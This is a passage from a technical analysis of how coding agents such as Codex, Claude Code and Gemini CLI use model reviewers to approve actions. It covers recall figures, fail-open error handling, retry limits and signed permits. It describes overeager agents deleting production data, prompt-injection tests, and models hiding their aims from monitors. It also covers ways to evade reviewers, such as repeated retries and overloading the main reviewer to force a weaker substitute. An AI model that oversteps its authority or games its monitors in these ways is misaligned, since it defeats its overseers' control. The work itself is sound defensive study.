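In manual mode, the user's approval is enough to run an action. Under Auto-review, it counts as evidence of authorization, and some actions are forbidden regardless of authorization. This limit is less firm than one in ordinary code, because a model interprets the policy. A user can also get around it by turning off the sandbox and approvals, unless an administrator prevents this. OpenAI's own administrators do so with managed settings that allow only the read-only and workspace-writing sandboxes and that staff can't change (OpenAI, 2026,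 *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*).

### What OpenAI measured

Trębacz and colleagues measured how often the reviewer denied requests that OpenAI staff had approved in March 2026. They also measured its recall, the share of bad actions it denies. For this they used existing and synthetic test cases, because real traffic inside OpenAI contained too few dangerous actions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
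| Real requests outside the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Recall on overeager actions, where the agent goes further than the user wanted | 90.3% |
| Recall on prompt injection (planted instructions) aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |
| Recall on prompt injection of all kinds, including destructive deletion and data tampering | 90.2% |
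| Runs from a harder benchmark, MonitoringBench, in which the reviewer would reject at least one action | 96.1% |

The difference between the two prompt-injection results matters most for irreversible actions. Adding deletion, tampering and any other remaining categories lowered recall from 99.3% to 90.2%, so recall on the added cases must have been below 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these cases because they weren't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. If so, some of the misses are errors in the test's labels. A separate result for serious deletions would better show how often the reviewer catches them.

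The 99.1% is also hard to interpret because it measures agreement with people who had already approved the requests, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand. A disagreement could be a false block or a mistake that the reviewer caught and the user missed.

If every disagreement is a false block, the reviewer blocks 0.9% of good actions and misses 9.7% of overeager ones. Its approval then divides the odds that an action is bad by about ten, almost the same as for the invented reviewer in the background section. For the three kinds of prompt injection in the 99.3% result, approval divides the odds by about 140. Approval is therefore strong evidence that an agent isn't following a planted instruction to steal secrets, but much weaker evidence that an overeager agent isn't about to delete something the user needs. These estimates hold only if the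 synthetic cases resemble real ones, which is uncertain.

OpenAI reports that its own red-teaming, in which people and automated tools attacked the reviewer, found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that is deliberately hiding its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk, including reading the agent's hidden reasoning.

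### Changes since April

OpenAI has kept changing the reviewer. Version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program, released on 9 July 2026, gave the reviewer new instructions. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer then mistook ordinary uploads of code to private repositories for attempts to steal data and blocked them. OpenAI restored the old policy on 13 July.

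Rules for missing verdicts don't help with a fault like this, because the reviewer was returning usable verdicts that were wrong. Running the new instructions on a sample of approved requests, as OpenAI had done in March, might have exposed the problem before release. Recall and approval figures apply only to the model and instructions that produced them, so the April results may not describe later versions well.

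Later changes were more modest. Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026) reports that pre-releases on 2 September adjusted when the reviewer runs. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's release notes, lists further work on the reviewer in version 0.170.0 (18 November). It also notes that version 0.167.0 (5 November) documented command rules that require fresh human approval. An organization could use such rules to require a person's approval for commands such as production deletions.

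## Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also lets a model approve actions in the user's place, through a feature called auto mode. It began as an optional preview, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented as a safer alternative to switching off permission checks. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would also make it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week.

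Anthropic defended the change with a study in which the model blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. If that result holds in real use, escalating from a model to a person may not provide stronger evidence.

### Which actions reach the classifier

The reviewer in auto mode is a classifier, here a second language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic's documentation, as of November 2026, gives a fixed order, and the first step that applies decides:

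1. Rules set by the user or an administrator allow the action, block it or require a prompt.
2. Claude Code allows read-only actions and edits inside the working folder.
3. The classifier allows or blocks almost everything else, including most shell commands.

In the database example, the agent could read and edit the configuration file without review, but the command to delete the production database would go to the classifier. If the classifier blocked it, the agent would usually get only the name of the matching rule as the reason. Some edits inside the working folder also need review, such as changes to the version history or to Claude Code's own settings.

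Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Some OpenAI staff had such rules for Codex, and they were common among Anthropic's users. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python. Narrower rules still bypass the classifier, so a destructive option added to an allowed command can get through. A stricter setting suspends those rules too, but delays each command.

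### What the classifier is given

When Claude Code itself sends the classifier a request, it includes the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the prose could persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and that planted instructions usually arrive in tool results.

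Anthropic tested other combinations. Adding the prose and results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen combination, however, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it proposes to cancel.

Claude Code fills one such gap itself by checking the version-control system for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, then showing the result to the classifier. The rule OpenAI describes for Codex doesn't require this evidence about what a command would destroy.

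The launch version checked actions in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean toward blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff. Flagged actions then went to a second stage, which reasoned before deciding. The second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

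Most actions are harmless, so cutting false blocks this much seems worthwhile on average. But for irreversible deletions, the extra misses could easily do more damage than the false blocks would have. Anthropic could have let the second stage clear only reversible actions and held the rest for a person to review. Its account instead describes one pipeline for every action that reaches the classifier.

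### Which blocks the user can clear

Anthropic divides the classifier's blocking rules into two levels. A "soft deny" blocks an action unless a listed exception covers it or the user has specifically asked for it. A "hard deny" blocks an action whatever the user has said. By default, the soft level includes production deployments and Terraform's "destroy" operation, while the hard level covers sending code or secrets to outside destinations.

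To clear a soft deny, the user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force push, which overwrites shared version history, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. Under these rules, Alexey Grigorev's request for a clean-up probably wouldn't have authorized the "destroy" command that wiped his websites. He would have had to name what he wanted destroyed, which might have exposed the mistake.

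To run an action under a hard deny, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users therefore can't override a hard deny within auto mode, but a model still has to recognize that the action falls under the rule. In the launch tests, which came before hard denies, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Making the rule unconditional doesn't by itself help the classifier recognize more attempts.

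A deny rule at the first step is firmer because ordinary software enforces it before the classifier runs. But software that matches the text of a command can miss the same command written another way, so an organization might want both kinds of rule.

### When there is no verdict

Auto mode blocks actions in most cases where the classifier gives no usable answer. What happens next depends on the cause, according to Anthropic's current error guide:

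| Cause of the missing verdict | What happens to the action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, times out or can't be reached | Blocked | The agent usually retries after a few seconds |
| The classifier's reply can't be parsed | Blocked | A retry usually succeeds |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of earlier content in the conversation | Blocked | A retry would fail again, so the agent moves on to other work |
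| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | The user decides, or Claude Code blocks it if nobody is present | The user can shorten the conversation |

In many sessions, Anthropic's server now reviews actions as part of its normal response to the agent. Claude Code blocks an action if the server returns no verdict on it, and stops the turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict.

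Earlier versions treated a refusal by the safety filter as an ordinary block, sending the agent the same message and counting the refusal toward the limit on repeated blocks. Claude Code now tells the agent that the refusal isn't a judgment about the action, much as Codex does for timeouts. The wording for users has also improved. In an older copy of Anthropic's *Error reference*, the message for an unreadable reply ended with "blocking it for safety", which a user could easily take as a sign of danger. Claude Code now tells users that the action didn't run because the check had no usable answer.

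One check fails open. When a helper agent finishes a task, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work. This seems reasonable because reading a report changes nothing by itself, and the main agent's later actions must still pass a check before they run.

If Claude Code recognizes a command that would delete something like the user's home folder, it prompts the user in the terminal and starts a two-minute countdown. If nobody responds in that time, Claude Code denies the command and the agent continues with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies such deletions immediately until the user sends a new message.

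### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total

After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions by hand. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

The total carries over for the whole session, so an agent can't avoid this limit by spacing out its attempts, as it could with Codex's limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews. But if each of 20 attempts had an 11% chance of getting through (the miss rate in Anthropic's study) and the classifier judged each one independently, at least one would succeed 90% of the time. As with Codex, the real chance is probably lower because the verdicts aren't independent.

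An unattended run may have nobody to take over when it reaches either limit. At launch, Claude Code ended the run in that case. Now it blocks the action and lets the agent keep working, so the agent can continue indefinitely even if its actions keep being blocked. An unattended run still ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server.

This makes sense for getting work done, because a blocked agent may have other useful tasks, while an agent without a reviewer can do little beyond reading and editing. But it seems backwards as a defence against an agent that keeps retrying a harmful action, because twenty blocks are a better reason for suspicion than ten timeouts.

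### What the testers approved

For its study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

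The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped. The other figures in this table follow from its totals:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
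| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

After the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, auto mode returns to manual approval and asks a person to decide. The top-left and bottom-left cells matter most for this step. Testers approved 85% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users paid no more attention to these prompts than the testers did, they would approve most of those commands.

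Users may well do better than the testers, who didn't know that a classifier had objected. Someone using auto mode hasn't just clicked through 50 prompts, and they know what they meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined at launch, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, and the user could have said directly whether they had. Asking a person therefore provides stronger evidence that an action is authorized, but it provides stronger evidence that the action is correct only if the person checks it. The study didn't test prompts that followed a series of blocks.

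### How far the study generalizes

With a sample this large, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear whether people behave the same way in their own work. The testers had no database of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live product, but knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful.

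The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. Many real mistakes look reasonable unless the reviewer knows, for example, that a server is shared. People who know the project might catch more of these mistakes than they did of the study's commands, and the classifier might catch fewer. The study also measured only how often each reviewer blocked dangerous commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so interpreting the 89% requires a false-block rate, but the 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version tested on different actions.

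The fall from 17% to 5% suggests approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because there are so many. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind each figure or explain how it chose when to plant the command. If it didn't choose the timing at random, people who reached 50 prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start.

Users' behaviour outside the study fits the same explanation. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. The high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The rejected plans show that people do object when they have something worth reading, but they may reject many plans because they want a different approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

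Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how much an approval lowers the odds that an action is bad. If the 3% of prompts that users reject are all harmless, and users miss 86.4% of dangerous commands, their approval divides those odds by only about 1.1. The classifier's approval divides them by about nine, given its 11% miss rate and 0.4% false-block rate. The figures come from different groups and tests, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if they were considerably off.

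Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that can cause serious harm, so they would show more of that harm even if people reviewed actions better than auto mode does.

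### Tests against deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

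Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure may slightly overstate the improvement, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to make the changes. If a starting rate of 12% had changed as the rate did on the unseen set, it would have fallen to nearly 8%. The improvement therefore seems real, though neither figure estimates how often the classifier misses ordinary mistakes.

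Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes several choices in designing any such reviewer. One is whether to block a risky change when the agent writes it or when the agent runs or publishes it. Blocking early stops work that might never have caused harm, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch a harmful change. Another is how much to show the reviewer, since more context helps it judge an action but also gives planted instructions another way to reach it.

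In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, compared Claude Code with Codex. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, using attacks developed against an older Claude model that wasn't among those tested:

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
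| Codex 0.144.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The result favours Claude Code overall but is weak evidence about its classifier. Claude's models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had many more attacks to stop, and cut the success rate by about 70%. Despite the zero successes, a few percent of similar attacks could still work, because there were only 72 scenarios and repeating one ten times is less informative than trying ten different ones.

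OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and Anthropic notes that the update could change the results. Trajectory Labs tested both products through its own browser connection, so the test left out any protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

The software developer Simon Willison accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode was better than constant approval requests. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the study's dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results.

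### Reviewing production changes by hand

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If that means answering the usual permission prompts, the advice conflicts with evidence from a study in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Even early in a session, people caught only 17%.

The advice makes more sense if it means slow, deliberate review of a few actions, which the study didn't measure. Anthropic made a similar distinction at launch, warning that auto mode could not replace "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The Gusto engineer seems to work this way, considering how catastrophic a mistake would be for each tool call.

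Neither the classifier nor the user is a strong enough check alone for the most dangerous actions. Suppose, as in the background section, that half of an agent's proposals to delete a production database are bad. With the figures above, about 1 in 10 of the proposals the classifier approved would still be bad, and so would nearly half of those approved by a user clicking through prompts. If a bad deletion did 500 times as much harm as holding the action, neither approval would be enough under the expected-loss rule.

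Switching to manual mode to add human review removes the classifier's approval check. A rule that requires a prompt for production commands keeps auto mode on for everything else, but such rules come before the classifier, so the person's review appears to replace the classifier's on those commands. In the study, that replacement would have lowered the catch rate from 89% to 13.6%.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the problem and writes a plan without editing the source code. The user can approve the plan and then let auto mode review the actions that follow. For the database deletion, the user could check which database the plan names and test its backup by restoring it on a trial server before approving the plan.

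## Gemini CLI's policy checker and a study of failure handling in agent code

Codex and Claude Code block most actions when the reviewing model gives no usable answer. Many other agents handle such failures less carefully. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular open-source agents, including Codex and Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and found that 30 had code that replaced an invalid reply with a default answer or passed a failure on as a normal result.

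The researchers studied call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The program might ask which tool to use next, whether a step succeeded or whether an action is allowed. They searched 13.4 million lines of code, checked 1,226 candidates and confirmed 496 call sites. About 48% of the models' outputs could determine what the program did next or run as code, and in 73% of those cases no person saw the output before it took effect.

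### What counts as a gap

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and someone who reads the code first may not notice what it leaves out. Weng and colleagues therefore had four AI agents work out separately what each call site needed and what it had:

1. One agent read the call site and described what it was meant to achieve, without describing how the code did it.
2. Another saw only that description and listed the constraints the call site needed, such as "the chosen tool must be one of those offered".
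3. Another saw only the code and listed the constraints it enforced.
4. The last compared the two lists.

All four ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and three of the paper's authors checked the results. A gap is any needed constraint that the code doesn't fully satisfy. The code might check it only on some paths, check it too late or too weakly, or not check it at all. In the worst case, labeled "conflicting", the code permits what the constraint forbids.

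Of 2,699 needed constraints, 63% had a gap. Most call sites (82%) had code checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfied every constraint on their list. These figures depend on how demanding the lists were, since a longer list gives the code more constraints to miss. The second agent had to justify each constraint with a concrete failure that would occur without it, which should have kept the lists fairly short. The reviewers agreed on nearly everything, but they were applying guidelines they had refined together, so their agreement is better evidence that they were consistent than that they were correct.

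Failing open accounted for 57 of the 130 conflicting ratings (44%), though conflicting ratings made up only about 2% of all the needed constraints. Including milder cases, the researchers found 146 fail-open gaps at 128 call sites.

The study also offers evidence on whether developers use stronger checks where more is at stake. Call sites that could steer the program had gaps in 61% of the constraints they needed, compared with 66% for other call sites. In 18 of the 23 agents with enough data to compare, the call sites that could steer the program were no better protected than the others.

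### Five of six paths end in "allow"

Gemini CLI's policy checker is one of the study's main examples of failing open. It appears to be the "context-aware security checker" in Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. That checker is off by default. When a user turns it on, a language model writes a policy for tool use based on the user's prompt. A model then checks whether each proposed tool call complies, and must return allow, deny or ask the user.

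Weng and colleagues found that the checker can return an answer in six ways, five of which allow the call. The checker allows the call if the model's reply is empty, the program can't parse the reply, or the request to the model fails. Only a reply the program can parse can lead to a denial. If the policy has no entry for a tool, the checker compares the call with an empty policy, which gives the model little basis for a denial.

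Suppose the agent in the database example asks to delete the production database while the model's provider is having an outage:

1. The checker sends the proposed deletion to the model.
2. The provider returns an error.
3. The checker catches the error and returns ALLOW.
4. Two later guards, which block a call if the checker reports an error, see an ordinary ALLOW and let it pass.

Both guards fail closed on an error, but the error has disappeared by the time they run. If the checker had had no error handling, the error would have reached the guards and they would have blocked the deletion. A Kubernetes webhook could defeat a failurePolicy of Fail in the same way, by returning "allowed" whenever its own database was down.

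The harm this could do depends on the rest of the program. Google presents the checker as an additional layer of protection, so a call it wrongly allows may still have to pass another rule or a confirmation prompt. Gemini CLI's separate, rule-based policy engine fails closed in a related case. According to Google's *Policy engine*, it denies a call when a rule requires asking the user but nobody is present.

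The developers may have wanted the agent to keep working during an outage in an optional feature. That would be reasonable for reading files, but the checker applies the same default to deleting them.

STORM, a program that writes research articles, has a check that approves a topic after some failures and rejects it after others. The check asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. But if the request fails, STORM rejects the topic and tells the user that the topic is inappropriate, although no model has judged it.

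### What the runtime tests covered

Weng and colleagues then tested whether the gaps mattered in practice. Of the 1,697 gaps, 290 were in places where a bad reply could reach code that would act on it. For 114 of those, enforcing the missing constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack or error.

The researchers grouped the 114 gaps into 60 mechanisms and tested 58 with a real model, deepseek-v4-flash, using up to ten wordings for each. Of these 58, 36 produced the bad result, as did the other two mechanisms, which needed no model. Small code fixes stopped the original attack or error in all 38 cases and blocked 23 of the mechanisms completely.

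Only one of the 146 fail-open gaps was among the 114. This doesn't show that failing open is harmless, because the tests mostly excluded provider outages. They covered cases where an attacker controlled some of the text the model read, or where the model made a mistake. A fail-open gap also wouldn't count if an attacker could get the model to return a readable "allow", because a better error handler wouldn't stop that attack.

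The researchers probably didn't test the Gemini CLI checker, because they screened out gaps that needed a non-default setting. This is uncertain because they did test one flaw in the assistant Khoj that depended on an option an administrator had to enable. The example is therefore good evidence of what the code does after a failure, but not of how often such failures occur or whether an attacker can cause them.

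In one test, of the browser agent Skyvern, a policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that carried out clicks never read the decision. The attack succeeded in four of five runs. No default for missing verdicts would fix this fault, because the engine had returned one.

The researchers privately reported all 38 working mechanisms to the maintainers and included their patches. The paper mentions no replies, and the reports covered the Gemini CLI checker only if it was among the 38. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no fix to the checker's failure handling in versions 0.55.1 to 0.64.0, which Google released between August and 14 October, though Google could have made a fix without listing it. The closest entry, for version 0.58.0, is about where the program declares its safety checkers. In version 0.59.0, Google made a separate check, on whether a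 user trusts a workspace, fail closed.

### Keeping "missing" separate

The safest way to handle these failures is to give a missing verdict its own value, distinct from "allow" and "block", and keep it until the gate makes its decision. In outline:

```
review(action):
    repeat:
        result = ask_reviewer(action, time limit 10 seconds)
        if result is complete and its label is exactly "allow" or "block":
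            return that label
        if this failure has no retries left, or 30 seconds have passed:
            return "missing"
        wait, a little longer each time

gate(action):
    verdict = review(action)        # if review() crashes, "missing"
    if verdict is "allow" and action is within this reviewer's cap:
        run the action
    else if verdict is "missing" and action is within the no-review cap:
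        run the action
    else:
        do not run the action
        tell the agent what happened
```

Only two branches can run the action, and each requires a specific condition. Anything the programmer didn't foresee reaches the last branch, which blocks the action. If the no-review cap permits only reading, the agent can keep investigating during an outage but can't edit or delete anything. If the reviewer can also answer "ask the user", as Gemini CLI's can, the gate needs one more branch that escalates the action.

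The gate's next step should depend on the type of failure. The retry limits below are judgement calls, and a builder should adjust them to suit the provider and how much a delay matters.

| Failure | Verdict | Retry | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Missing | Once or twice, before the overall deadline | The reviewer didn't answer in time. This is not a judgment on the action. |
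| Rate limit | Missing | After the wait the provider asks for, if the deadline allows | The reviewer is busy. Continue with work that needs no review. |
| Server error | Missing | Twice, with a longer wait the second time | The reviewer is unavailable. The action has not run. |
| Empty reply | Missing | Once | The reviewer returned no answer. The action has not run. |
| Truncated or malformed reply | Missing, even if the readable part contains "allow" | Once, with more room for the answer if it was cut off | The gate couldn't read the answer. This is not a judgment on the action. |
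| Unknown label | Missing, even if it resembles a permitted label | Once, repeating the permitted labels | The reviewer gave no valid verdict. The action has not run. |
| Refusal by the reviewing model | Missing, with a lower no-review cap | Not with the same request; escalate | The reviewer declined to assess the action. Do not resend or reword it; wait for a person. |

A truncated reply counts as missing even when it seems clear, because "allow" may have been the start of "allow only if the backup is recent". Guessing at an unknown label is also risky, because a program that searches the reply for "allow" would find it in "I can't allow this".

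The messages distinguish an outage from a denial, as Codex's now do for timeouts. But they shouldn't encourage the agent to find another way to do the same thing, because an action that needed a review before the outage still needs one.

Unlike an unrelated outage, a model's refusal to assess an action may be evidence that the action is bad. If the model in the background example refused to assess 5% of bad actions but only 0.1% of good ones, about 1 in 3 of the refused actions would be bad. A gate that lets small edits through during an outage should therefore hold any that the model refuses to assess.

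A program can also run a model's refusal as code. The coding agent Codewhale runs a model's reply as Python if it contains a certain marker. In one test by Weng and colleagues, the model declined to run an attacker's code but mentioned the marker in its explanation. Codewhale then ran two fragments of that explanation as Python.

### How often to ask again

Retries work well for brief, unrelated failures. If 2% of requests fail at random, about 1 in 125,000 actions will have no verdict after three attempts. But during an outage all three attempts fail, and the extra requests add load to a provider that may already be overloaded. The gate therefore needs both a limit on attempts and a deadline for the whole review.

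The limit can be hard to choose. According to Releasebot, version 0.55.1 of Gemini CLI began treating exhausted capacity as a final failure, "to prevent retry hangs". Two weeks later, version 0.57.0 introduced silent retries for capacity errors in some contexts. These changes seem to concern model requests in general, not just those from the policy checker, but a gate has the same tradeoff between waiting too long and giving up too early.

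Each retry also gives a bad action another chance of approval. Suppose an attacker's planted text confuses the reviewer, so that it blocks a bad action 50% of the time, returns something unreadable 45% of the time and allows the action 5% of the time. With no retries, the action has a 5% chance of running if the gate fails closed and a 50% chance if it fails open. With a gate that fails closed, one retry after an unreadable reply raises the chance to about 7%, and unlimited retries raise it to about 9%.

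The gate should never retry after a readable "block". If it kept asking until the answer changed, a reviewer that sometimes approves by mistake would eventually approve the blocked action.

### When a weaker model takes over

If the usual reviewer remains unavailable, the gate could use another model. This can be better than holding every action, because an approval from a weaker reviewer is still some evidence. But the cap should reflect the accuracy of the reviewer that gave the verdict.

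In the background example, the usual reviewer missed 10% of bad actions and blocked 1% of good ones. Its approval was enough to allow an action with a potential loss of up to about 980 H, where H is the cost of holding the action. Suppose a substitute misses 40% of bad actions and blocks 5% of good ones. About 1 in 236 of the actions it approves would be bad, so its approval is enough only when the potential loss is at most about 236 H.

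The gate could accept the substitute reviewer's approval of an edit that might lose 20 H. A deletion that might lose 500 H should wait for the usual reviewer or a person, because the expected loss would be 2.1 H. If the substitute inherited the usual reviewer's cap, the gate would let that deletion run. An attacker who could overload the usual reviewer could then choose the weaker one.

The loss of accuracy can be hard to predict from another test. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models applied written rules to specific cases. On difficult US tax calculations, with the whole statute in the prompt, GPT-5.2 got 30% right and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B got 34%. When the models had to search the statute with tools, GPT-5.2 rose to 60% and Qwen3.5-35B fell to 11%.

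Anyone who chose the smaller model as a substitute based on the first test would have badly misjudged how it would do on the second. These results don't measure how often a reviewer would miss a bad command, because calculating tax is different from approving commands, and the test counted timeouts and unreadable answers as wrong. But the reversal is a good reason to test a substitute inside the gate where it will work, with the same transcript and tools.

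*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes a more formal process for selecting a substitute. The system first rules out any substitute that lacks the required authorization or falls below a minimum level of trust, then ranks the rest by factors such as reliability, speed and cost. If a check on the output fails, the system can retry, switch to a substitute, escalate to a person or stop. The design is untested. It would probably work better with a separate minimum trust level for each action class, because a single minimum would be either too strict for edits or too loose for deletions.

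### Permission that a crash can't create

A different approach is to require a signed permit for each action. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a gate that works like this:

1. The gate converts the proposed action to a standard form, so that requests that differ only in layout look the same, and computes a fingerprint from it.
2. It checks the action against a fixed policy and the current state of the system, and decides to permit, defer or deny it.
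3. If it permits the action, it signs a permit that contains the fingerprint, the policy version and a record of the system's state. The permit also expires.
4. The software that carries out actions checks the permit and refuses to run anything without a matching one.

If the gate crashes before it signs a permit, no permit exists and the action can't run. The gate also denies the action if the policy is missing or the system state is unavailable. The agent can't reuse an old permit for a different action because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

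Fatmi tested a prototype on one ordinary computer. The prototype denied or deferred the action in all 200 tests with a timeout or an emergency stop, though after only 200 tests the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. It also rejected all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit. Its median decision time was about 2 milliseconds.

Fatmi also reports 99.93% "coverage" in normal operation, defined by the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit. Taken literally, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without one, which is hard to reconcile with the zero successful bypasses. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose.

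Requiring a permit would not by itself have fixed the Gemini CLI checker, because the checker's error handler produced an explicit "allow" and passed it to the later guards. A gate like Faramesh's would also sign a valid permit after a failed check if it relied on a model's verdict and treated errors as approval. Faramesh largely avoids this problem by using fixed rules instead of a model's reply to make the decision.

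If a gate needs a model's judgement, the signing code could read the reviewer's original reply directly. An error handler elsewhere in the program then couldn't get a permit, because it would have no reply to pass on.

### A readable "allow" can still be wrong

None of this helps when the reviewer returns a well-formed "allow" for a bad action. Fatmi treats whether the user intended an action as outside Faramesh's scope.

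In most gates these mistakes probably do more harm than accidental failures. In the background example, 1,000 of 100,000 actions are bad, and the reviewer misses 10% of the bad ones. If the verdict is missing at random for 1% of actions, the reviewer assesses 990 of the bad actions and allows 99. A gate that fails open also allows the 10 that the reviewer never assessed, so 109 bad actions run. Failing closed prevents about 9% of those. Failing closed matters far more if an attacker can make the review fail at will, as with the browsers' revocation checks.

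The agents that Weng and colleagues studied were better at reading replies than at judging them. They enforced 97% of their constraints on replies in code, but 72% of the constraints that the replies needed still had a gap. Code can confirm that "allow" is a permitted label, but that doesn't establish whether the agent wants to delete the trial copy of a database or the live one. To find that out, the gate has to check the database directly, for example by looking up whether customers are connected to it.

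## A gate that depends on how an agent's skill was verified

The gates in Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI check each action when the agent proposes it. If an agent follows instructions written in advance, an organization can do some of that checking earlier. It can inspect the instructions once, record how thoroughly it inspected them, and require fewer approvals while the agent follows them.

Such instructions often come as a skill, a folder of instructions and code for one kind of task. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the folder must contain a text file called SKILL.md and can also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads each skill's name and description at the start, the full instructions when it uses the skill, and the other files as it needs them.

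The format has no dedicated field for a signature or for the result of a review. It has an experimental field where a skill's author can list tools as "pre-approved". If an agent program applies this field, the skill's author, who may be a stranger to the user, can decide which commands need no approval.

Some of the skills people share through public marketplaces are malicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports high-severity security findings in 5.2% of 31,132 skills. It left out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and these may well have included more of the malicious ones.

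Most known attacks are simple. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from the marketplace ClawHub, and 607 (86%) presented a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors, so blocking a skill by either doesn't help for long.

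### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes treating every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it. Each skill gets a signed manifest, a file that lists the skill's signer, version, verification level and capabilities. A capability is a kind of action with a target, such as deleting files in a particular folder.

Before a session starts, the runtime (the program that runs the agent) checks the signature and the signer's authority to award that level. It refuses to load the skill if any check fails. Nobody can raise the level during the session. If the agent tries to change the skill, the change needs approval like any other irreversible action, and the organization must verify the new version before the next session.

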